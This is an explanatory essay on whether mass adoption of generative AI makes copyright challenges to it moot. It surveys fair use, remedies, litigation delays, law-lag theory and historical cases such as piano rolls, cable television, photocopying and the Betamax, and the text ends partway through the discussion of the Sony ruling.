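# Can widespread use of an AI tool make the legal challenges to it moot?

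## What the argument claims and the legal terms it depends on

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or music on request. To build it, companies have copied huge numbers of books, articles and programs, mostly without asking the owners, and many owners have sued. AI companies had faced nearly 200 lawsuits by September 2026, most of them over copyright, and courts had resolved very few, according to *US government argues that fair use applies to OpenAI’s training of LLMs*, a post on the copyright blog Walled Culture. Meanwhile the products spread. Fortune (2026) put OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, at roughly 800 million weekly users in April.

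Some people argue that once very many people use an AI tool, lawsuits against it and any laws passed later come too late to matter. Proponents of this adoption argument often call the legal challenges "moot", which causes confusion. In everyday speech a moot point is one of no practical importance, but a case is legally moot only when a court can no longer grant any effective relief, which happens much less often.

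### How its proponents put it, and the opposing worry

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, gave a blunt version of the argument in a 2024 talk at Stanford University. Schmidt suggested that if the United States banned TikTok, students should tell a language model to copy the app, take its users and music, and release the result at once. *Ex-Google CEO Schmidt advised students to steal TikTok’s IP* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reported that Schmidt then said this was not advice to take everybody's music illegally. Schmidt said an entrepreneur whose product took off would "hire a whole bunch of lawyers to go clean the mess up", and that if nobody used the product, the copying would not matter. Schmidt later had the video of the talk taken down.

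Read literally, Schmidt's argument is about timing. His entrepreneur needs the lawyers because the product succeeded, since nobody bothers to sue over a failure. The company still has to pay its legal costs, but the entrepreneur is betting that it will be able to afford them by the time they come due.

AI companies and their allies have been more careful. The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023, and OpenAI replied the next month that millions of developers and more than 92% of Fortune 500 companies were building on its products. By late 2026, OpenAI had rewritten the opening of its page on the suit, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, to emphasize medical research, small businesses and local newsrooms, and to mention that the Times also uses AI. The United States (2026) supported OpenAI in a September filing, arguing that language models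 already help researchers make major breakthroughs and that constraining them through a misreading of copyright law "would thwart such creative and scientific progress". Khosla Ventures, an early investor in OpenAI, also filed a brief supporting the defendants, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*.

OpenAI's defence is that its copying was lawful. The figures about users and breakthroughs show how much harm a loss would do, and they imply that a court would not dare to rule against the company. None of this quite amounts to a claim that widespread use has made the lawsuit moot.

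Critics of the industry object to behaviour much like what Schmidt advised. In July 2025 a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on AI companies' use of pirated books. In the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Too Big to Prosecute?* (2026), the chair, Senator Josh Hawley, accuses large technology companies of doing whatever they want and counting "on the lobbyists and the lawyers to fix it later". He complained that federal agencies had prosecuted individuals for downloading pirated files but had left the companies alone. Maxwell Pritt, a lawyer for authors suing Meta, testified that Meta had pirated well over 200 terabytes of books and articles. He said Meta had first looked into licensing, with two people working on it part-time, and gave up because it would take too long.

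Another witness, Michael Smith of Carnegie Mellon University, recalled that in the early 2000s many people in technology said enforcement against file sharing would be ineffective and would stifle innovation. He was now hearing the same about AI. In 2020 Smith and colleagues had surveyed more than 40 peer-reviewed papers on digital piracy and concluded that enforcement did reverse the harm to creators. This is decent evidence that law can still have an effect after a habit has spread, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because a pirated song replaces a sale much more directly than a trained model does.

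The witness friendliest to the AI companies, Santa Clara University law professor Edward Lee, also gave the adoption argument no support. Lee thought two judges had been right to find AI training lawful in the cases before them, but still wanted Congress to stay out until the courts had settled the matter by working through the 44 suits then pending.

### The premises

Written out, the argument runs like this:

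1. An AI tool spreads faster than courts and legislatures act.
2. Once the tool has spread, undoing it costs too much.
3. So the legal challenges to it no longer matter.

The claim about speed looks plausible for AI copyright. Nearly three years after the Times sued, no judge had ruled on whether OpenAI's training was lawful. The gap exists partly because courts are slow and partly because companies choose to release products before any court has ruled, as Pritt's account of Meta suggests. If the adoption argument worked as a rule of law, it would reward whoever moved fastest while the question was open, which is the concern the hearing's title raised.

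Programming is probably the best example for the claim about cost. In *AI has no copyright?* (2026), Andres Guadamuz, an intellectual-property scholar at the University of Sussex, cited Google's report that AI generates 75% of its new code, up from 25% in 2024, and another estimate of about 50% for new code generally. Guadamuz was writing about whether anyone can own AI-written code, not whether training was lawful, but the reasoning is similar. Guadamuz argued that either large amounts of software have no copyright protection or the law has to accommodate the change, but then allowed that existing law may already cope. Others say that even paying would be impossible. President Trump called licensing every work "not doable" in mid-2025, according to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), and the government argued in its 2026 filing that only the largest companies might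 have the capital for licence fees.

Even if both claims are true, the conclusion follows only if undoing the tool is the only thing a legal challenge could achieve. But a court can leave a product running and make its owner pay. The owner might also have to buy licences or retrain the model on different material. Plagiarism Today's *Why Copyright Won’t Kill AI* (2024) took this middle position early, arguing that generative AI is here to stay in some form but that a defeat in court would still change it significantly. Adobe and Nvidia had already launched systems trained on licensed content, which suggested that it was at least possible to build them another way.

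### The law in brief

Copyright gives its owner control over copying and distributing a book, song, article or program. Anyone who copies or distributes the work without permission infringes, unless an exception applies. Copyright covers the particular expression, so anyone can use the facts, ideas and general style.

Whoever does the copying is directly liable. Secondary liability is responsibility for other people's infringement, for example when a company encourages its customers to infringe with its product. An AI company that copies a million books onto its servers faces a direct claim. If a user then gets the model to output a chapter, the parties may dispute whether the company or the user did the copying, and so which kind of liability applies to the company.

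The main defence in the American AI cases is fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying. Teaching, criticism and research are the classic examples. The defendant has to raise it and carries the initial burden of proving it. Judges weigh four factors, which Dorrell, in *The AI copyright question has no easy answers*, sets out for general readers:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new or serves a new purpose
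- the nature of the copied work, with creative works getting more protection than factual ones
- how much of the work the defendant took
- the effect on the market for the original, or market harm

No single factor decides the case. The number of people who use the defendant's product is not one of the factors, though it can matter indirectly as evidence about purpose or the market.

Courts may apply these factors separately to training, which is the copying of works to build a model, and to outputs, which are what the model then produces for users. Lee's written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2025) treats outputs as separate uses, which can infringe even where the training was fair. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reads the government's filing in support of OpenAI as urging courts to draw the same line. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs,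 US government included, against New York Times*, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, agreed in its brief that training ChatGPT's models was likely fair use, but argued that fetching web pages and reproducing them in the chatbot's answers likely is not. There may therefore be no single answer to whether ChatGPT is legal. A judge's ruling on the company Anthropic was also split, finding its training on books fair but not its collection of pirated copies. Anthropic later settled with the authors for $1.5 billion.

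The main remedies a copyright owner can ask for after winning are damages and an injunction. Damages are money, either for proven losses or as statutory damages, which the law sets per infringed work and which require no proof of loss. An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A judge can award damages and refuse the injunction. The Times and the other news publishers want damages for each article, and Rijo gives the number of works at issue as 10.8 million. Damages counted this way depend on the number of works copied, so a company does not reduce them by gaining users.

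All of this is civil law, under which the copyright owner sues. The government brings criminal copyright cases, and Bhamati Viswanathan, a law professor who testified at the hearing, said prosecutors must show that the infringement was wilful and that it was for commercial advantage or gain. If prosecutors decline to act, an author can still sue.

A federal lawsuit starts with a written complaint in a trial court, called a district court. The judge may dismiss weak claims early. The two sides then exchange documents and testimony, and either can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, sued OpenAI in September 2023, and the Times sued three months later. In April 2025 a dozen similar cases came together before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. The parties asked Stein for summary judgment in September 2026. Hendrix reported that Stein accepted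 56 briefs from outsiders that November.

Stein's decision will not bind other trial judges. In June 2025, two judges of the same California court ruled within days of each other, one for Anthropic and one for Meta, but disagreed about pirated copies and market harm. OpenAI relies on both rulings. The Times answers that the plaintiffs in those cases never showed AI outputs competing with their work, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). The loser in a district court can go to a court of appeals, whose decisions bind the trial courts in its region, and then ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, which it usually declines to do. This process takes years, and an early win for an AI company is as open to reversal as an early loss.

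### Four things "moot" can mean

Someone who calls the legal challenges moot could mean any of these:

1. There is no longer a live case. No order the court could make would help the person suing.
2. The use has become lawful, because a court has held it to be fair use or a new statute permits it.
3. No court will order the tool stopped. The company may have broken the law and may owe money, but the product stays available.
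4. Officials will not enforce the law, or legislators will change it.

Lawyers use "moot" only for the absence of a live case. The other meanings are predictions about how judges will rule on fair use, what remedy judges will choose, and what prosecutors and politicians will do. OpenAI says its use is lawful. Hawley fears that nobody will enforce the law against companies of that size. Schmidt's remark fits best with the prediction that the tool will survive and its owner will pay something.

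An invented case shows how much these can differ. A company sells a coding assistant, a program that writes and corrects software on request. Ten million programmers use it, a plausible number given that one study Guadamuz cites found 92.6% of developers using such a tool at least monthly. The company trained it on other people's code without permission, and some of them sue for damages and an injunction. (GitHub's Copilot faced a roughly similar suit in 2022, parts of which a California court dismissed, as The Decoder reported.) The judge finds that the training was not fair use, because the company sells the assistant as a replacement for the plaintiffs' own paid software. The judge declines to shut it down, since ten million people rely on it at work, and orders the company to pay for each program it copied. Two years later Congress creates a compulsory licence, a rule that lets anyone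 train on code without permission for a set payment.

One of the assistant's ten million users had said from the start that the lawsuit was moot. This was right if it meant that no court would shut the assistant down, and the number of users was a large part of the reason. It was also right if it meant that the law would adapt, since Congress did change the law, though the company now pays every year. It was wrong if it meant that the company had done nothing unlawful, and the number of users made no difference to that. It was also wrong if it meant that there was nothing left to decide, because the plaintiffs wanted money for past copying and the court could award it.

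If the judge instead found the training to be fair use, the suit would fail and the assistant would keep running as before, so the user would seem to have been right. But the company would have won on the questions of the training's purpose and its harm to the market, and might have won with only two hundred users.

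## Whether law lags behind technology

The adoption argument starts from the claim that an AI tool spreads faster than courts and legislatures act. People have said the same about new inventions for a century, usually calling it "law lag" or "the pacing problem". In AI copyright, the dates mostly support the claim. But the law can be slow to answer for several reasons, and not all of them help the company that moved first.

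### A century of the idea

The American sociologist William Ogburn gave the idea its best-known early form in 1922. He argued that machines and other material things tend to change first, and that the customs and laws people use to live with them change later, sometimes many years later. He called the gap a cultural lag.

Ogburn's main test was industrial accidents. When most people worked on farms or with hand tools, work injuries were rare, and an injured worker could sue an employer whose carelessness had caused the harm. Factories and railways made injuries common, but American states relied on the same negligence law into the 1910s. Then they passed workers' compensation laws, which require employers to pay set amounts for injuries regardless of fault. He thought the country had needed such laws since sometime between 1850 and 1870 and had got them by about 1915, a lag of roughly half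 a century.

The end date of the lag is reliable because statutes are dated. The start date is a judgement about when accidents had become common enough. Ogburn had no early accident records, so he inferred it from figures on coal, iron, railways and employment. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a history of the concept, reports that critics attacked it for this subjectivity. The concept still survived for a long time, partly because it let social scientists take sides while appearing impartial.

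Ogburn's own account also shows that the law was already responding to workplace accidents by 1841, when courts in England and the United States began to excuse employers if a fellow worker had caused the injury. American legislators also had a model for compensation laws, since Germany had adopted compensation in the 1880s. Ogburn attributed part of the delay to the fact that workers needed the change, while society as a whole had to vote for it and pay for it. So much of this lag was a political dispute that workers lost for decades and then won. By 1922, when machine industry was firmly entrenched, 42 of the 48 states had compensation laws.

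David Collingridge, a British academic, added the problem of entrenchment in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can change it cheaply but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the rest of the economy has adjusted to it and change is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma, and it resembles the adoption argument's claim about cost. One of his examples was lead in petrol, which engine makers had come to design around. Lead was eventually removed from petrol, but it took decades. Collingridge still thought control was possible, and he wanted societies to prefer technologies that they could correct later.

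Larry Downes, an American writer on business and technology, argued in a 2009 book that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change only incrementally. The claim about technology has decent evidence, because anyone can plot the growth of computing power. Nobody has a comparable measure for law, and Downes relied on examples from fields such as privacy and copyright.

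Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, and his colleagues popularised the term "pacing problem" in 2011. Marchant argued that many statutes assume technology stays still, and that the legislatures, agencies and courts that could update them have become slower. This explains well why new statutes take so long, but it explains less about lawsuits, because a court can apply an old statute to a new machine as soon as somebody sues.

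### What the critics object to

Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, pointed out in 2007 that people use "law lag" for several different problems. A new technology may call for a new rule, or it may be unclear how an existing rule applies to it. The existing rule may also cover too much or too little, or may have lost its purpose. Many inventions raise none of these problems. For example, nobody had to amend the law of theft when smartphones appeared.

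Meg Leta Jones, an American scholar of technology law, objected in 2018 to the idea that technology arrives from outside and law can only react. She argued that law also shapes what people build, and that people have to decide whether a device is new in any way that matters. AI training is a reasonable example. Fair use was already in the statute when the companies copied the books and articles, and their defence depends on it.

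Biber, Light and colleagues (2017) made the most historical objection, in *Regulating Business Innovation as Policy Disruption*. They called recent scholarship on companies such as Uber and Airbnb "ahistorical", because businesses had been upsetting regulators' assumptions for well over a century. They argued that problems arise when a rule presumes a certain kind of business. A fire inspector can easily arrange to check a 500-room hotel with full-time staff, but would find it much harder to check a spare bedroom that its owner, who has a day job, rents out ten days a year. A rule that presumes a hotel doesn't fit the spare bedroom, even if everybody agrees that guests need a way out in a fire.

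They sort these mismatches into four types:

- end-runs, where a company exploits an ambiguous law
- exemptions, where it uses an express loophole
- gaps, where the existing rules simply don't apply to it
- solutions, where the new business removes the problem that the rules were meant to solve

A regulator can then block the newcomer, exempt it, apply the old rules even if they fit badly, or write new ones. Letting it grow untouched is therefore a choice, and they warn that it will probably put an end to the old rules. They favour treating old and new businesses alike unless there is a good reason not to.

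Biber and colleagues deal with regulation and set private law aside, so their scheme fits copyright suits only by analogy. AI training would come closest to what they call an end-run, although that term suggests evasion, and the companies say they read the law correctly. Biber and colleagues also point out that speed is not enough. Copyright law stopped both Napster, the music-sharing service, and Aereo, which streamed broadcast television, although both were innovative and fast.

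### No rule, an unclear rule and an unenforced rule

People who say the law has not caught up with AI may mean any of three situations, and a late legal answer has a different effect in each.

The adoption argument is strongest where no rule exists. Before workers' compensation laws, for example, an American worker whose injury was nobody's fault generally had no claim against the employer. When legislators fill such a gap, the new law normally applies only to future conduct, so anyone who acted earlier keeps the benefit.

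Fair use law already exists, but it is unclear how it applies to AI training. When a court decides, its ruling will normally cover copies made years earlier as well as future ones. A company that kept copying during the case may therefore owe more at the end than it would have at the start.

**The rule is clear, but nobody enforces it.** The pirated books come closest to this. Downloading a pirated novel to read for free infringes copyright, yet prosecutors had left the AI companies alone, as Senator Hawley complained. The example is imperfect because two California judges disagreed about whether a lawful later use, such as training, changes whether the download infringes, and because authors sued Anthropic over its pirated copies and won a settlement.

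A copyright owner who does not act loses something in the last two situations, because American copyright law generally gives three years to sue after a claim arises. The number of people using the tool does not change that deadline.

### How fast AI and the lawsuits have spread

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, reported 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025. The Pew Research Center found that 34% of US adults had used ChatGPT by early 2025, about twice the share in 2023. The company counts accounts active in a given week, and Pew counted anyone who had ever used ChatGPT, so neither figure measures how much people would miss it.

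Lawsuits have multiplied too. The usual count of American copyright suits against AI companies comes from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website run by Edward Lee, the law professor who testified at the Senate hearing. These suits are a narrower group than the nearly 200 lawsuits of all kinds mentioned earlier.

| Date | US copyright suits filed so far |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | more than 30 |
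| August 12, 2025 | 47 |
| December 5, 2025 | 65 |
| February 7, 2026 | 80 |
| March 10, 2026 | 90 |
| May 5, 2026 | 105 |
| August 29, 2026 | 138 |

In February 2026, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Updated U.S. Map of Copyright Suits v. AI Companies* (2026) predicted that the number of suits would pass 100 by the end of the year. It passed 100 by early May, when several publishers and the novelist Scott Turow sued Meta and its chief executive, according to beSpacific's *Mark Zuckerberg sued for copyright infringement by Elsevier, book publishers* (2026). In October 2025, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Updated Map of US copyright suits v. AI* (2025) had listed Amazon and xAI as the only notable American companies that had not been sued, but both have been sued since.

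Plaintiffs filed 91 suits from August 2025 to August 2026, or about seven a month. The trade group Copyright Alliance counted eight new ones in November (Harfield, 2026, *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*), so the rate seems to have held through the autumn.

The totals overstate the number of separate disputes. The site ChatGPT Is Eating the World counts every case filed, including those that courts later combined and those that plaintiffs dropped. Its August list, *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026), also includes record companies' and publishers' suits against pirate libraries, and a pension plan's suit against Adobe. One dispute can also become several cases. In June 2026 a California judge ruled that authors could not sue a group of AI companies together merely because all had allegedly used the same pirated books, and split the claims against all but Anthropic into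 five new actions, according to a Bloomberg Law story that Currier reposted.

Part of the growth comes from an earlier success, Anthropic's settlement, because owners could decline their share and sue on their own. Bloomberg Law's *‘Chicken Soup’ Publisher Adds to Copyright Suits of AI Giants* (2026) described the second such suit, by the publisher of the "Chicken Soup for the Soul" books against Anthropic and seven other companies. These owners turned down money to keep their claims, which suggests they did not think widespread use had made the claims pointless.

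Judged by how quickly courts rule, law does lag behind technology. In February 2026, ChatGPT Is Eating the World counted 107 suits worldwide, 81 of them American, but only seven decisions on AI training.

### Where the time goes in a lawsuit

Much of the delay comes from ordinary procedure, and the AI cases show each step of it.

A defendant usually begins with a motion to dismiss. The judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. Judges threw out most of the claims in several early AI cases, including the authors' suit against Meta in November 2023, but the central claim about copying tended to survive. Plaintiffs can also rewrite a weak complaint. In the artists' suit against Stability AI, an image-generator company, the judge dismissed much of the case in October 2023 and let a revised version go forward in August 2024, so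 it took ten months just to settle which claims the artists could pursue.

Discovery, the exchange of documents and testimony, comes next. In AI cases the evidence includes training data and internal messages about where it came from, and the parties dispute access to it. OpenAI had deleted two sets of books obtained from a pirate library, and the authors suing it wanted to know why. The company said its lawyers' communications about the deletion were confidential. In October 2025, about two years after the Authors Guild sued, the magistrate judge ruled that OpenAI had given up the right to withhold those communications.

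Consolidating cases can save work, but it can also delay them. A panel of federal judges can send similar cases from around the country to one court for pretrial proceedings. The dozen cases before Judge Stein can share one round of discovery, and OpenAI does not have to argue the same point before a dozen judges. But new suits keep joining. Columbia Journalism Review described how the New York court added publishers' suits, including one from U.S. News & World Report, to a group that already included the Times, other news organisations and individual authors. Older cases may then have to move at the group's pace, and any suit filed elsewhere may still return to its original court for trial.

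When a few people sue on behalf of many, the judge must first decide whether the group's claims are alike enough to try together, a step called class certification. With books, that means working out who owns the rights to each one. Certification takes time, but it can also end a case quickly. Three authors sued Anthropic, and in July 2025 the judge let them represent a class of copyright owners, the first such class in an AI copyright case. That multiplied Anthropic's potential losses, and within two months it agreed to settle.

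Parties normally can't appeal until the trial court has finished. An interlocutory appeal is an exception that lets an appeals court take up one question in the middle of a case. In the federal courts, it usually needs the agreement of both the trial judge and the appeals court. It can produce an answer that matters to everybody sooner, but the rest of the case often stops. Programmers suing GitHub over Copilot got permission for one in 2024, and the case was still on appeal in August 2026. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, noted in summer 2026 that there was no early appeal of the June 2025 ruling in which writers lost to Meta on fair use, and that a trial on other issues was still to come.

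In the longest example, Thomson Reuters sued ROSS Intelligence in 2020 over an AI tool for legal research, a much smaller product than ChatGPT. The judge declined to decide fair use in 2023, invited the parties to try again in 2024, ruled against ROSS in February 2025, and allowed an immediate appeal that May. The appeals court also ruled against ROSS in September 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026). It took six years to get one answer, and the court that gave it distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI.

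### How fast a court can go

*Tracking The Slow Movement Of AI Copyright Cases* (Davies and Naydonov, 2024) predicted that the copyright questions would not be settled until about 2033. Davies and Naydonov are lawyers at White & Case, and Davies represented Oracle in its suit over Google's copying of Java code, which ran from 2010 to 2021. The smartphone patent fights also lasted about 11 years, and each appeal alone takes around a year. Davies and Naydonov saw this slowness as a feature of a system in which judges learn from one case after another, and they saw no reason to expect the AI training cases to move faster than these earlier cases.

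Their forecast was wrong about how soon a court could rule, though it may yet be right about a final answer. Book authors sued Anthropic in August 2024, three months before the article came out, and Judge William Alsup ruled on fair use ten months later, in June 2025. He did so before deciding whether the authors could represent a class. The case was also simpler than the one in New York, with one defendant, one kind of work and one legal claim. The Times had been in court for 33 months before the parties in its case asked for a ruling on fair use.

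A judge can act even faster with a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before the case is decided. The plaintiff must show, among other things, that it will probably win and that money later would not repair the harm. In the Napster case, the trial judge granted one within eight months. So a court can stop a popular service early, but only if it is fairly confident about the law, and courts have lacked that confidence about AI training.

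Quick cases can also leave the law unsettled. Because Anthropic settled, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's ruling, so authors got money but no rule that binds anyone else. Morrison Foerster, a law firm that represents OpenAI, wrote in February 2026 that final answers on training were unlikely that year.

### Who pays for the delay

While copyright owners wait for a ruling, they pay legal bills and compete with the AI product. A novelist generally can't sustain this for years as a large publisher can, which is one reason authors sue as a class. Evidence can also disappear, as the dispute over the books OpenAI deleted suggests.

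AI companies keep their revenue and users while a case is pending, the advantage Schmidt's entrepreneur was counting on. They also face about seven new plaintiffs a month, and each new model trained on disputed works may add to the claims against them. A company as large as OpenAI can probably tolerate that uncertainty.

ROSS announced in December 2020, within a year of being sued, that it was closing, and blamed the cost of the lawsuit. It had been out of business for four years when the trial court decided whether its copying was fair use.

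## Widely used technologies that the law came to permit

ROSS closed before it could benefit from the delay in its case. Makers of player-piano rolls, cable television operators, government libraries with photocopiers, Sony and Google all kept operating while copyright owners sued them, and all of them won. These cases best support the adoption argument, because the technologies were already widespread when the courts ruled and nobody had to withdraw them.

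| Technology | Available from | Use around the time of the ruling | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player-piano rolls | 1880s | 70,000 to 75,000 instruments (1902) | 1908: no infringement |
| Cable television | late 1940s | about 3 million homes in 1968, 9 million in 1974 | 1968 and 1974: no infringement |
| Library photocopying | 1959 (first popular office copier) | about 85,000 article requests a year at one of the two libraries sued | 1973: fair use; 1975: Supreme Court tied |
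| Home video recorder | 1975 | 5 to 9.5 million | 1984: maker not liable |
| Google's book search | 2004 | more than 20 million books scanned | 2015: fair use |

Most of these disputes appear in *Generative AI* (2025), slides for a talk by Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at the University of California, Berkeley. She quoted David Ladd, head of the US Copyright Office in 1982, who complained that the demand for proof of harm had become an "assault weapon" against copyright. Ladd was thinking of photocopying, video recorders and home taping of music. Samuelson thought he was assuming that making many copies must harm copyright owners, and that courts had mostly refused to make that assumption.

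### Player-piano rolls

A player piano plays music from a roll of perforated paper. As the roll moves, each hole lets air into the mechanism and sounds a note. American companies made at least a million rolls in 1902. The Apollo Company sold rolls of two songs, "Little Cotton Dolly" and "Kentucky Babe", without paying White-Smith, the music publisher that owned the copyrights, and White-Smith sued.

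The publisher had the exclusive right to copy the songs, so the case depended on whether a piano roll was a "copy". In *White-Smith v. Apollo* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court decided that it was not. The justices looked at how Congress had used the word elsewhere in the statute, such as in the requirements that owners deposit two copies with the Librarian of Congress and that infringers forfeit "every sheet". A copy of a piece of music therefore meant "a written or printed record of it in intelligible notation", and even the people who made the rolls could not read them as music. Lower courts had reached the same answer for years, and Congress had amended the copyright law during that time without correcting them.

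The Court mentioned the number of instruments and rolls only to explain why the question mattered to composers and publishers. It came closer to the adoption argument when it noted that a broad reading of "copy" would also cover music boxes and phonograph records, and doubted that Congress had meant to let judges suppress them by injunction. But this argument depended on what legislators had known when they wrote the law, so it would have applied equally to a device with few owners, provided Congress had heard of it.

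Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes agreed with the result because of the earlier decisions, but he thought that in principle anything that mechanically reproduced a tune should count as a copy. If the statute was too narrow, he thought Congress should change it.

Congress did so the next year. The Copyright Act of 1909 gave composers control over mechanical reproduction, but subject to a compulsory licence. Once a composer had allowed one recording of a song, anyone else could make their own for two cents a copy. The licence was partly a response to the Aeolian Company, a large maker of player pianos that paid songwriters. According to Mostly IP History's *Player Pianos and the Origins of Compulsory Licensing*, critics increasingly suspected that Aeolian wanted the courts to recognise a right over rolls after it had bought up most popular music, which would have let it dominate the market. The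 compulsory licence let Aeolian's rivals use the same songs at the same price.

So companies could keep making the rolls, but they had to pay. The payment was only two cents, and Congress didn't raise it until the 1970s. The new right covered only music copyrighted after the Act took effect, so White-Smith still got nothing for "Kentucky Babe".

### Cable television

The first cable systems served towns where hills blocked television signals. An operator put up a tall antenna, ran wires to people's houses and charged a monthly fee. The television stations had paid for the films they broadcast, but the cable operators paid the film owners nothing. United Artists sued Fortnightly, which ran systems in West Virginia.

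Under the 1909 Act, a copyright owner controlled public performances of a work. In *Fortnightly v. United Artists* (1968), the Supreme Court reasoned that broadcasters perform a film but viewers do not, and that a cable system was more like a viewer because it did roughly what a good antenna would do. The federal government had asked for a compromise that would make cable operators liable in some situations, but the Court refused and left any compromise to Congress.

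The justices heard a version of the adoption argument. Justice Abe Fortas, the only dissenter, acknowledged predictions that full liability could destroy a valuable new industry, and the opposing prediction that complete freedom would let cable overwhelm local stations. He favored the ruling that would do the least damage to existing copyright principles until Congress acted.

By 1974 cable had about three times as many subscribers as in 1968. Operators had also begun to bring in stations from distant cities by microwave, which went well beyond helping people receive their local channels. CBS sued one operator, and in *Teleprompter v. CBS* the Court again found no performance. If cable's popularity had driven the rulings, the second case should have been easier than the first, but three justices dissented at least in part, compared with one in 1968.

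Congress had meanwhile been trying to rewrite the whole copyright statute since 1955, and the dispute over cable delayed the work from 1967 to 1974. The resulting 1976 Act defined "perform" broadly enough to include cable retransmission, but it gave cable operators a compulsory licence to carry broadcasts in return for fees set by law and paid to the copyright owners.

Cable operators had nearly thirty years of free programming before they had to pay. Their size may well have helped them bargain in Congress over the terms of the licence, but they won in court because of the word "perform", and they lost that protection when Congress redefined the word.

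### Photocopying

Williams & Wilkins, a publisher of medical journals, sued the federal government because the National Institutes of Health library and the National Library of Medicine photocopied whole articles for researchers free of charge. In 1973 the Court of Claims, which heard money claims against the United States, ruled 4–3 that the copying was fair use.

The majority relied on the libraries' non-profit purpose and on the publisher's failure to prove substantial harm. It also gave weight to custom. People had always copied passages for their own use, first by hand and later also with typewriters and early copying machines, and the judges thought that a photocopier should not make the practice unlawful. Of the five cases, this one comes about as close as any to treating a widespread habit as a reason to permit it. Justice Harry Blackmun later objected that the tedium of copying by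 hand limits how much people copy, and that a photocopier removes that limit.

The judges also feared that medical science "would be seriously hurt if such library photocopying were stopped". But no court could have ordered the libraries to stop, because the law allows a copyright owner to recover only money from the federal government. Williams & Wilkins wanted a royalty, and a ruling in its favour would have made the libraries pay for copies or make fewer of them.

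The publisher appealed, and in 1975 the Supreme Court split four to four after Blackmun withdrew from the case. The tie left the lower court's decision standing but set no precedent, and the Court issued no opinion. Brauneis (2018), a copyright scholar who drew on the justices' private papers, concluded that if Blackmun had voted, the Court would have ruled against the libraries by one vote, even though photocopiers were by then ordinary office equipment.

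In the 1976 Act, Congress allowed libraries to make single copies for private study and research under certain conditions. A national commission then studied photocopying and found no need to require licences, because publishers were doing well. It hoped that publishers would offer licences voluntarily, and the Copyright Clearance Center began to sell them.

Those licences later changed the law for some users. In 1994 an appeals court ruled against the oil company Texaco for letting its research scientists photocopy journal articles, partly because the company could have bought permission from the Clearance Center. Samuelson says the Center "cured" the market failure that had made unpaid copying look reasonable. Copy shops that sold packs of photocopied course readings to students also lost. University teachers did better, and publishers largely failed when they sued a university in Georgia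 over book chapters posted online.

Federal libraries won their photocopying case in 1973, but Texaco lost its case in 1994, when photocopying was far more common. Texaco was a commercial firm, and by 1994 there was a practical way to pay for copies. So a ruling that permits unpaid copying may not last if licences become easy to buy, even if many people have come to rely on it.

### The video recorder

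Sony began selling the Betamax, a home video recorder, in 1975, and Universal and Disney sued in November 1976. Universal's parent company was about to test its own home video product, a laserdisc system, and the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Betamax Case* suggests that Universal may also have wanted to keep Sony from capturing the market first.

The studios did not want to sue their own audience. They argued that viewers infringed copyright by taping films and programmes, and that Sony was responsible because it had sold them the video recorder. They asked for damages, Sony's profits and an injunction against making and selling the recorder.

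#### What owners did with it

Each side surveyed several hundred Betamax owners in 1978. Most of the argument was about "time-shifting", which means recording a programme, watching it once later and then erasing it. The U.S. Supreme Court described these results:

- In the studios' survey, 75% of owners used the machine for time-shifting half or most of the time.
- In Sony's survey, 96% had recorded programmes that they would otherwise have missed.
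- About 82% of the people Sony surveyed watched as much ordinary television as before, or more, and 83% said the recorder had not changed how often they went to the cinema.
- The average owner had between 25 and 32 tapes, and both surveys found owners avoiding advertisements at least a quarter of the time.

The evidence of tape collections and skipped advertisements helped the studios, since a person who keeps a film on tape has less reason to rent it or watch the rerun. The rest of the evidence helped Sony. The studios also conceded at trial that they had suffered no harm so far, and their experts admitted that time-shifting alone would not do much harm. The trial judge ruled for Sony in 1979.

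An appeals court reversed that decision in 1981. It held that home taping could not be fair use because viewers added nothing of their own to the programmes. It suggested that Sony might pay a continuing royalty instead of having the machine banned.

#### The ruling

At the Supreme Court's second hearing of the case, in October 1983, Sony's lawyer told the justices to expect about 9.5 million recorders by the end of the year, in around 10% of homes with televisions. Samuelson's figure is 5 million households at the time the case was before the Court. Both figures may be right for different dates, since the Court had taken the case in 1982 and the number was growing quickly.

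Sony won by five votes to four in January 1984. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, borrowed a rule from patent law that someone who sells copying equipment is not liable for what customers do with it if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The Court found that time-shifting was such a use for two separate reasons.

First, many copyright owners did not mind home taping. Officials from the professional baseball, football, basketball and hockey leagues testified that they had no objection to it. A public television station in Los Angeles published a guide that authorised some home taping for 58% of its programmes. Fred Rogers, whose children's programme reached more than three million families a day, said that taping was a service to parents.

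Second, time-shifting (recording a programme to watch later) was fair use even when the copyright owner objected. It was private and non-commercial, the programmes were already free to watch, and the studios had not shown that it was likely to harm them.

Stevens, writing for the majority, did mention the size of the audience. He said that if millions of owners were taping sports, religious and educational programmes whose producers welcomed it, the business of supplying recorders "should not be stifled" because some people also taped the studios' films. He ended by saying he saw no sign in the statute that the elected representatives of millions of television viewers had made home taping unlawful.

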